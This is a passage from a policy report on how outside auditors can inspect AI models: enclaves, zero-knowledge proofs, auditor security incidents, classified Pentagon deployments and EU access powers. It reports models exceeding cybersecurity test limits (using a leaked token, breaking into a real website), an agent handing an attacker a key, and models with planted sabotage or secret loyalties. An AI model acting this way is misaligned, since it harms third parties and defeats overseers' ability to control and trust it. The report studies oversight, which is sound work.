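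The row on reading weights and activations is too coarse to settle a dispute, because it puts an auditor who copies the weights in the same category as one who reads a few activations on the developer's servers. The matrix also has no row for the staff interviews, board minutes or incident files that METR's reviews and the AI Assurance Levels depend on.

The ratings are expert judgments, and most of the real cases behind them did not involve auditors. The case closest to an audit is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta had let the weights leave its servers, an arrangement few auditors ask for today.

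### Why the auditor also needs secrets

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that a fair arrangement has to protect both sides:

1. The developer has good reasons to hide the weights, the design of the model, its training methods and data, and the details of its safeguards.
2. The auditor needs some of the same things, such as activations, training data or a version without safeguards.
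3. The auditor has to hide the tests, because a developer who has seen them can train the model on them, deliberately or by accident.
4. The developer wants assurance that the auditor keeps to the agreed limits and stores material safely. The obvious way to get it is to watch the auditor work, which can reveal the tests.
5. Current arrangements protect the developer's secrets and leave the auditor to trust the developer's promises.

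In their notation, *P* is what a party wants to keep private and *R* is what it needs to learn from the other party. The subscripts m and e stand for the model's owner and the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when each party needs to learn something the other wants to keep private, so that *P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ are both non-empty.

The third premise is well founded, because a model trained on the auditor's drafting tasks could pass the test and still invent rulings in other letters. The auditor may also need to hide the scoring method. Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk to the case of Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel.

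Some test designers already act on this concern. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and did not send their fully private set through the company's interface. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. This shows that contamination is common, but not that developers have misused tests an auditor gave them in confidence. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, states that contracts and promises not to log prompts have "long kept external test prompts confidential".

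The fourth premise is weaker. Bucknall and colleagues concede that a developer may have no explicit need to see the auditor's tests. For instance, it could look for attempted theft by monitoring how much data leaves its servers, without reading the auditor's prompts.

Outsiders can't judge the quality of a secret test, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vet evaluators and that less sensitive tests could be more open. Secrecy can also limit what an audit finds. After ARC, METR's predecessor, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues would rather have the developer share more about the model, even if the auditor then wastes time rediscovering known faults. That seems right for a test that will be used again, but an auditor could publish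 a test once it is retired.

### Working on the developer's premises or through a restricted interface

When an auditor works on the developer's computers at its offices, the weights and documents stay where they are. The developer still has to trust the auditor not to repeat what they read. The auditor gives up much more privacy, because the company's administrators can log every query and every file opened. During METR's six days at OpenAI, the investigators had to ask staff for data, so the staff could tell from each request what the investigators were looking into.

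Structured access removes the need for a visit. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a version in which a researcher sends a question to the model's owner, the owner approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer. The software, PySyft, comes from OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. EleutherAI, a research group, used it to let outsiders examine a language model's unpublished training data. NIST, the US standards institute, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' material, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

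This method suits questions that the auditor doesn't mind revealing, such as how many training documents mention a certain drug. It doesn't suit secret tests, because the owner reads each question before approving it and can refuse awkward ones. The auditor must also trust the owner to run the approved code on the real data. The developer's secrets can still leak if someone combines many individually harmless answers. For example, next-word probabilities can reveal the size of a model's hidden layers.

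### Secure enclaves

Secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, can hide data even from the computer's owner, as well as attest to the software they run. Trask and colleagues use one to run secret tests on a secret model:

1. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into it and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's digital signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it.
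3. The chip signs a hash of the software in the enclave. The developer and the auditor each compare it with the hash of the software they expect, which they can rebuild from its public source code.
4. If the hashes match, the developer uploads the weights and the auditor uploads the tests, both over encrypted connections. Code runs only if both have approved it.
5. The enclave sends overall scores to the auditor and shuts down.

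Each side may also redact parts of its own code. The enclave then restricts those parts to approved operations that cannot send data out, such as adding two tables of numbers. The encryption slows the computation by less than 5%.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the first trial, which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ran in 2024. As stand-ins for a secret model and secret tests, they used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The trial took 28 minutes, nearly all of it spent agreeing on what to run. The auditing side could see the model's design.

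In August 2026 Google DeepMind had its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tested inside an enclave. AVERI used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry body that maintains benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the replies.

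This is good evidence that two organisations' lawyers and engineers can agree to such a test, but weaker evidence that the method is ready for the largest models. Flash-Lite is a light model that ran on a single graphics chip, whereas a large model needs many chips working together. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

An enclave also doesn't remove the need for trust. Trask and colleagues explain that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer could break the protection by colluding, and that a leak of the chip's secret numbers would also break it. In this pilot the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model. Google could not have read the tests alone, but it could have done so with the manufacturer's help. An auditor with very sensitive tests should prefer a cloud company that has no stake in the result.

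If only overall scores leave the enclave, the auditor can't read the transcripts, and average scores failed to reveal two of the three planted saboteurs in Anthropic's trial. The parties should therefore agree beforehand on a way for the auditor to read individual replies. Running the audit in an enclave also doesn't establish that the model inside is the one customers use, so the auditor still needs to compare the hash of that model's weights with the hash of the deployed weights.

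### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With one, a developer could prove that its training data contain none of a photographer's pictures while keeping the data secret. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system for this called ZkAudit:

1. **Commitment.** The developer publishes hashes of the training data *D* and the weights *w*, with a proof that training on *D* produced *w*. Without that proof, it could commit to a cleaned-up copy of the data.
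2. **Computation.** The auditor sends a function *F*, such as a search for similar pictures. The developer runs it privately and gets the result *y* = *F*(*D*, *w*).
3. **Proof.** The developer creates a short proof that *y* is the correct result for the data and weights behind the published hashes.
4. **Check.** Anyone can verify the proof, in about 10 milliseconds.

The proof step is slow because the developer must turn every small operation into equations. To prove that *b* is *a*/*c* rounded to the nearest whole number, for example, the developer shows that 2*a* + *c* = 2*cb* + *r* for some *r* that is at least 0 and less than 2*c*. For 7/3, which rounds to 2, this gives 17 = 12 + 5. Training a model involves an enormous number of such operations. In 2024, proving one training step on one image took up to 328 seconds.

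The audits were affordable because the models were small. A copyright check on 1,020 pictures of flowers cost $108. Comparing how a film recommender would behave after different training cost $8,456, mostly because the developer had to prove the training twice.

Proofs for language models have improved since then but remain slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on a model with seven billion parameters. Proving one run took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. At that speed, the ministry would need nine machines running around the clock to produce a proof for each of its 2,000 letters a day, and more for the leading models, which are far larger. The paper's own method takes only milliseconds, but its proofs disclose some of the model's weights and activations.

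*NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so that many machines can prove different layers at once. Each layer's proof is only a few kilobytes, and the checker compares the commitment to the weights with the model's announced identity. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long proofs of training take for models of up to 13 billion parameters, by adding up timings of separate operations on artificial data rather than timing a complete proof. A developer would compute the commitment to its weights once and could reuse it in later audits.

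*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that full zero-knowledge proofs suit occasional audits in which the parties want to trust only the mathematics, spot checks suit heavy continuous use, and enclaves suit parties willing to trust the hardware. These recommendations fit the costs of each method, but ZkAudit has limits that faster machines won't remove. It reveals the model's design to the auditor and *F* to the developer, so it doesn't keep the auditor's tests secret. An auditor also can't write *F* without knowing what fault to look for.

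### When the auditor is the weak point

Every protection on the developer's side can fail if someone breaks into the auditor's systems. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), four developers gave METR access to their internal models and shared non-public information, such as how they used those models. An attacker who got into METR's systems might therefore have reached material from all four.

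METR (2026) describes two security incidents from that year. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server. An AI-written program was supposed to require a login, but a flaw silently disabled it. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key to its model account, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own tests also use huge amounts of computing, and the key could not be given a spending limit.

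In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to gain access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff, and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query its unpublished test data through its public transcript viewer. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had probed the same page, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

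METR sorts its data into four tiers: published material, ordinary work with public models, access to private models or hidden chains of thought, and confidential business information. These tiers limited the damage in March, because the researcher had no access to the two most sensitive tiers and the stolen key gave access only to public models. The separation partly failed in May, because someone had put transcripts from sensitive models into a database meant for ordinary ones. METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public services to a separate system.

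The losses were computing credits, not weights or trade secrets, so the incidents are better evidence that attackers target auditors than that auditors leak developers' most sensitive information. Hurel and colleagues recommend security checks on evaluators before they receive access, hardware login keys, and credentials that expire automatically. They make developers and evaluators jointly responsible for many of these controls. Joint responsibility matters because METR, for example, could not have fixed the missing spending limit alone.

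Auditors' tests can also harm outsiders. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone beyond the limits of two third-party cybersecurity tests. In a test by the UK institute, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and it opened accounts with outside services. In a test by Irregular, a security company, a target's made-up name matched that of a real website. An OpenAI model broke into the site because the test, which should have been sealed off from the internet, was not.

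OpenAI responded with a review of its terms for outside testing rather than finished rules. The review was to cover how it approves requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and what it expects of testers on isolation, passwords, monitoring, when to stop a test, and reporting incidents. Two weeks later it tightened network access and permissions, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes these as changes to OpenAI's own research systems.

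Stricter terms would make some tests less informative. The UK institute had turned off the filters and allowed internet access so that the agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. Banning both would prevent such incidents, but the test would then understate what the model can do. Allowing connections only to approved sites would restrict the test less.

### Security as a reason to refuse

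A developer can also use security as a pretext for secrecy that has nothing to do with attackers. Bucknall and colleagues point out that secrecy about training data can help a company defend itself against copyright claims, and that a company may want to hide which version it submitted for testing if customers get a different one. They add that outside evaluations are mostly voluntary, so a developer who dislikes an auditor's terms can refuse to take part.

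RUSI's first recommendation is "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation". A developer could still use RUSI's matrix to resist such evaluation on security grounds, because it shows some risk in every kind of access and has no rating for the risk of leaving a model unexamined. Hurel and colleagues themselves oppose blanket restrictions and want protections to fit the particular evaluation.

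A developer who refuses a request should therefore have to say which harm it fears and why a safer arrangement would not prevent it. The developer can easily justify not letting an auditor download the weights, since the auditor can run most experiments on the developer's servers. It would be much harder to justify refusing to tell the ministry's auditor when the model was last updated, or how often it invented rulings in the developer's own tests. Those facts might embarrass the company, but nobody could use them to copy the model or attack anyone.

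## Classified deployments and researchers with security clearance

The government decides who may see the logs of a model on a military's classified network, so an auditor cannot gain access even by accepting all of the developer's conditions. Anyone who shares the logs without permission may be committing a crime.

### Clearance and need-to-know

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. The United States has three levels (confidential, secret and top secret), which reflect how much damage a leak would do. Researchers need a government agency or one of its contractors to sponsor them, and with rare exceptions they must be US citizens.

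A clearance sets the upper limit on what someone may see. Within that limit, the need-to-know rule requires whoever holds a record to agree that the person needs that particular record for an authorised government task. The most sensitive work takes place in special access programmes, which keep lists of the people admitted, and a top secret clearance doesn't put anyone on those lists.

Suppose a researcher with a top secret clearance wants to find out whether a model invents details in intelligence summaries. To read one session, the researcher needs an account on the right network, admission to any programme that the prompt mentions, and the agreement of the office that holds the log. That office can refuse even if the researcher wants to check its own use of the model. Drawing a random sample of all sessions would be harder, since someone would need admission to every programme that appears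 in it.

Nationality can restrict access even when nothing is classified. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend access to two of its commercial models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees.

### Many users and few inspectors

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. Only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher user count than the senior official's,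 from the Pentagon's top AI officer. The two counts appeared within a day or so of each other, and they can't both be right if they count the same people.

Most of the Pentagon's use of generative models requires no security clearance. *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the platform's version of ChatGPT is for work with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. An auditor without a clearance could therefore examine the Pentagon's largest deployment if the Pentagon agreed. But the Pentagon also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks and into special access programmes.

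Few people appear to check these systems. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The office mainly supports policy and testing, and the military services have their own staff for responsible AI, so the ratio of three people to 1.7 million users overstates the shortage. Even so, three people can't do much to examine models that half a million colleagues use every day.

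### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to run its models on the classified networks of the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company published its account the next day and added to it on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes four arrangements that affect who can inspect the model:

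- The model runs only in the cloud, and not on devices in the field.
- OpenAI runs the safety stack, keeps "full discretion" over it, and does not supply versions without safety training.
- OpenAI runs and updates classifiers. It says the whole arrangement will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions.
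- Security-cleared OpenAI engineers help the military use the models, and security-cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop".

These researchers work for OpenAI, so their role is closer to internal oversight than to an independent audit. In military usage, a human "in the loop" usually approves each action before it happens. But OpenAI says only that its researchers will "help improve systems over time", which sounds more like occasional feedback.

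OpenAI's post also quotes some contract clauses, but these cover what the Pentagon may do with the models. They allow "all lawful purposes", subject to named laws and policies. The post describes the safety stack, the classifiers and the researchers only in OpenAI's own words, so readers can't tell whether the contract requires the Pentagon to accept them.

The classifiers could catch some breaches, but others would be harder to detect. An analyst might type the same request for a summary of forty people's movements whether those people were foreign soldiers or American protesters. The clause added in March prohibits "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, so OpenAI would also need evidence of the analyst's intent. The contract also prohibits the model from independently directing weapons where law or policy requires human control, but the record of a commander's approval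 is in the military's files, not the model's log.

OpenAI's post leaves at least four questions open:

| Question | What OpenAI has published | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompts do the researchers see? | Only that they are "in the loop" | If they see only flagged prompts, they can't find what the classifiers missed |
| How long do the logs last? | Nothing | A complaint about a strike or about surveillance may come months later |
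| Whom may the researchers tell? | Nothing | A researcher who finds a breach may not be allowed to describe it to OpenAI's own executives if they lack clearance |
| What happens if they object? | OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke its terms | Ending the contract is too drastic a response to one doubtful session |

Later statements mostly concerned who may use the models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that intelligence agencies could use them only after "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the contract contained such a provision, since it would keep the models out of urgent intelligence work. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.)

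In September, a freedom-of-information lawsuit produced over 400 pages of Pentagon contracts with four developers. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. That section may answer every question in the table.

The files also contain a clause in which the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the final contract omits it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Outsiders cannot judge whether the safety stack complies with the contract until they know which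 text the parties signed.

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer, but it is unclear whether the others received them. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but this is weak evidence because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks. Anthropic had refused to sign such a contract without bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The defence secretary then designated the company a "supply chain risk", but a federal judge overturned the designation in August.

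In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies authorised on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) observe in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon did not add evaluation staff or equipment to match.

### Cloud, air-gapped and edge deployment

In a cloud deployment, the model runs in a data centre operated by the developer or a cloud company. An air-gapped deployment runs on a network with no connection to outside ones, and an edge deployment runs on a device in the field, such as a drone or a soldier's laptop. Cloud and air-gapped deployments overlap, since a classified cloud is normally cut off from the public internet. OpenAI's researchers therefore can't read classified sessions from their usual desks. For an audit, who operates the servers matters more than whether the network is isolated, so the table compares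 a classified cloud with an air-gapped copy that the military runs itself.

| Deployment | What someone can record | Who can read it | How new filters arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified cloud | Prompts, chain of thought, tool calls and filter decisions; activations with extra instrumentation | The military, and the provider's security-cleared staff if they have need-to-know | The developer can install them |
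| Air-gapped copy run by the military | The same, if the military turns recording on | The military, and the developer only by invitation | Someone carries them in, and the military decides whether to install them |
| Edge device | Text, if the software saves it; activations only briefly | Whoever recovers the device or receives its data | When the device reconnects or returns to base |

Lack of space is rarely the reason for failing to keep text, even on a small device. A chain of thought of 20,000 tokens takes up about 80 kilobytes. Activations need far more space. In a small model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, each stored in two bytes, the activations for one token take up 32 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 262,000 bytes, and those for the whole chain of thought take up about 5 gigabytes. A log kept on the device is also easy to lose. If an enemy shoots down a drone before it has sent its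 records home, investigators may never recover them, or the enemy may read them first.

OpenAI argues that a cloud-only deployment can't power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the device. A drone does need one if it has to keep flying when an enemy jams its radio link. But a weapon with a working link could take instructions from a model in a distant data centre, and such a model can also propose targets for people to strike.

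### A strike that Anthropic could not account for

The US military was already using Claude for this kind of work in the war with Iran. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used it through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On that first day, an American airstrike killed 120 schoolchildren. In June 2026 Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in that strike, and he said he did not know.

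To answer the question, an investigator would need three records:

1. Claude's log, to see whether it proposed or ranked the target.
2. Maven's log, to see whether an analyst accepted that proposal and passed it on.
3. The military's strike order, to see whether this was the target that the aircraft hit.

A developer would normally hold at most the first record. Even with a complete log of Claude's sessions, Anthropic could have known that the model listed the building but not whether anyone acted on the list.

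Amodei's answer is weak evidence about what Anthropic recorded. The company may have had no access to the sessions, security-cleared employees may have had access but been unable to tell him, or Claude may have played no part. His answer is better evidence that the public can't count on a developer to explain its model's role in a military operation, even after more than three months. OpenAI's arrangement might preserve the first record, since its safety stack handles the requests, but OpenAI has published nothing to show that it would have the other two. Only someone the military allows to see all three sets of records could trace the whole decision.

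### Evaluators who work for the president

If developers can't see enough, the government could instead check its own use of AI. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argue that it would check for some faults and not others. They worry about hidden objectives, especially "secret loyalties", in which someone has trained a model to advance a particular person's or group's interests whenever it can. A model used for intelligence work might then overlook evidence that incriminated the official it was trained to favour.

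Evaluators in the executive branch have much more reason to look for loyalty to a foreign state or to the model's developer than for loyalty to the president or to their own superiors. The executive branch also has ways to obtain a model loyal to its own leaders. It awards defence contracts worth up to $200 million each, grants export licences for AI chips and can bring antitrust cases. A company that wants its favour might bias a model without being asked.

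The argument about motives is sound, but there is little evidence that anyone has done this. The closest precedent Dillingham and colleagues cite is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. An appeals court found that the White House had unconstitutionally coerced the companies, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. The executive branch also doesn't have a single set of interests. A new president's appointees would be happy to expose a model that favoured the previous president, but less happy to expose one that favoured whoever held the office.

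The Pentagon's organisation is a more ordinary reason for doubt. The chief digital and AI officer is responsible both for spreading AI through the department and for overseeing its responsible use, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The officer reported to the deputy secretary of defence until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. In its January 2026 strategy, the department also asks for models free of any usage policy that might limit lawful military applications. An official in this position has a reason to avoid findings that would delay a deployment, even if nobody has planted a secret loyalty.

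### What the 2026 defence act requires

Congress sets much of US defence policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and requires the Pentagon to assess all its major AI systems by January 2028. The framework must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The section does not mention logs, and gives developers and outside auditors no access.

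The chief digital and AI officer leads the team, and every member named in the section is a defence official. The team may use other agencies' assessments only if those agencies are in the executive branch. The law therefore does nothing about the conflict of interest that Dillingham and colleagues describe.

The schedule is also slow compared with how quickly the Pentagon adopts models. Its January strategy calls for deploying new frontier models within 30 days of release. A model that entered service in May 2026 could be in use for 20 months before the deadline for assessing it. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step, so missing a deadline doesn't trigger a briefing.

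A system counts as "major" only if, among other conditions, at least 500 people in the department use it each year. GenAI.mil clearly passes that threshold, but a targeting tool with 400 users would not. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the most powerful systems might have few users, and that the law doesn't make clear how the Pentagon will assess them. Special access programmes are an example, since they exist to keep the number of users small.

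A second provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), creates a committee of senior defence officials to plan for AI more advanced than today's, including how people could override it. The committee sets policy and doesn't inspect particular models. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the committee's report, which is due on 31 January 2027. The committee was due to be set up by April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of it by the end of June, but they note that the law did not require the Pentagon to announce it.

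The intelligence agencies have separate rules. The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* extends their AI policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models on classified systems, and calls for tests, including of fairness and lawfulness. It also states that its new rules do not authorise intelligence officials to tell a vendor to make a model favour a viewpoint. This is weaker than a ban, and it does not apply to military commands outside the intelligence community.

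None of these sections specifies where security-cleared researchers can report problems. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department, which might give them a way to do so if Congress passes it.

### Who else could look

The Pentagon's inspector general already has broad rights to the department's records, and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In principle, the inspector general could obtain all three records needed to trace a strike. But the secretary can stop an audit that involves operational plans or intelligence, although Congress must then be told. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025. The office is therefore better suited to investigating a commander's misuse of a model than to investigating a bias that benefits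 the president.

Security-cleared staff who work for Congress don't depend on the president for their jobs. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, either in an existing agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. The GAO would be a natural place for it, because its auditors already examine classified programmes. But its October report, which the Senate requested in 2024, covers guidance, responsibilities and staffing rather than the behaviour of any model. The GAO can only recommend changes, and in the same report it suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations. Congress may also lose interest when the president's party controls it.

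Outside auditors such as METR or Apollo Research have more experience testing models. However, they would need the government to sponsor their clearances and accept their need-to-know, so the department they were auditing could exclude them. They would also have to submit their writing to the government before publishing it.

The best arrangement would probably combine the last two. Congress could employ the team, hire outside specialists for it, and authorise their tests by law, so that the Pentagon could not simply deny that they had a need to know. The team could run many tests with invented cases, such as the same evidence of corruption against officials of different parties, on a copy of the deployed model with its actual system prompt and filters. Only questions about how officers had used the model would require the operational logs.

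Until such a team exists, Dillingham and colleagues suggest that independent researchers test the commercial models that many government offices use. Researchers with only a customer's access would probably miss a well-hidden loyalty, as the API-only team did in Marks and colleagues' auditing game. Their findings also might not apply to a version that a developer had altered for the military. The Pentagon could check whether the weights had been altered by letting a security-cleared inspector compare the hash of those on the classified network with the hash of the commercial version. If the hashes matched, researchers without clearance could study the same model, though not the prompts and filters around it.

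## Legal powers to demand access

The Pentagon can turn researchers away because no law gives them a right to enter. Most auditors of commercial models also have no legal right of access, and METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute have all relied on developers' consent.

### Invitation, contract and legal power

An auditor who depends on a developer's invitation can inspect only what the developer offers, and only until the developer ends the offer. For example, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe.

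A contract makes the developer's offer of access binding. Suppose the ministry's contract for the drafting assistant lets its auditor see the model's version history and the developer's logs of the ministry's sessions. If the developer then refuses access, the ministry can sue or stop paying. But the developer has to agree to that clause first, and the clause doesn't let the auditor see other customers' records.

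An authority with a legal power to demand access does not need the company's agreement. It states what it wants and why, and can seek a penalty if the company refuses.

A developer who can refuse can also set the terms. OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review. A developer with more to hide can simply invite nobody, and the public may never learn that anyone asked. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public knows of the summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. (Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that supports the licensed verifiers proposed in a bill discussed below.)

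Access by invitation can be much faster, though. METR's team was inside OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The European Commission, whose enforcement powers began on 2 August, sent OpenAI its request about the incident in October and was still assessing the reply in December.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and puts extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. Other EU rules cover very large online platforms and high-risk uses of AI.

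| Instrument | Who gets access, and to what | Trigger | Secrecy | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | The Commission: documents and information | A compliance check, or a substantiated request from the Commission's scientific panel | Officials must protect business secrets | Requests to more than 30 companies |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission: the model itself | Insufficient information under Article 91, or an investigation of systemic risk | The same, with duties on the experts | None announced |
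| Code of Practice | Internal and external evaluators: models and information | A risk assessment before or after release | Terms agreed with the developer | Part of signatories' voluntary commitments |
| AI Act, high-risk logs | National authorities: automatic logs | A reasoned request | Officials must protect business secrets | Main duties begin in December 2027 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Vetted researchers: platform data | A national regulator's reasoned request | Researchers must protect the data but publish their results | Applications open since October 2025 |

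Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documentation that the Act requires and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". It can fine a company that ignores the request or gives incomplete or misleading answers.

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the information gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient". The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert from the scientific panel". The Commission may then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The maximum fine for refusing is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

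The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to include model weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Access may also extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". On paper, that is more than any outside evaluator described so far has received. The regulation came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

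The regulation also helps keep an auditor's tests secret from the developer. The Commission may order a developer to switch off logs that would show how the Commission used its access, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. An invited auditor would have to negotiate for the same protection.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider any contracts they had with the developer or another developer over at least the previous 12 months. This doesn't automatically exclude organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, but they gained their experience through the kind of relationship the Commission must examine. Experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain adequate security. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

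### From voluntary documents to formal requests

The Commission first used its power to request information in August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

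OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their break-ins. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. This is only modest evidence that legal powers obtain more information than voluntary requests, because outsiders don't know what was missing or whether the replies supplied it.

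The Commission now plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that these could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, they had not begun. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information", so it had not yet demanded access to either company's models.

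The implementing regulation lets the European Commission use its evaluation powers to demand access before it opens an investigation. At that stage it can also order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. If it finds the companies' replies insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. The scientific panel could also prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert. The Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping control, but has not announced an alert.

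Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. METR's three investigators needed six days on site and extensive help from an AI model to study one incident at one company.

### The dispute over the research exemption

The break-ins happened during tests, and the AI Act has two exemptions for research. Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

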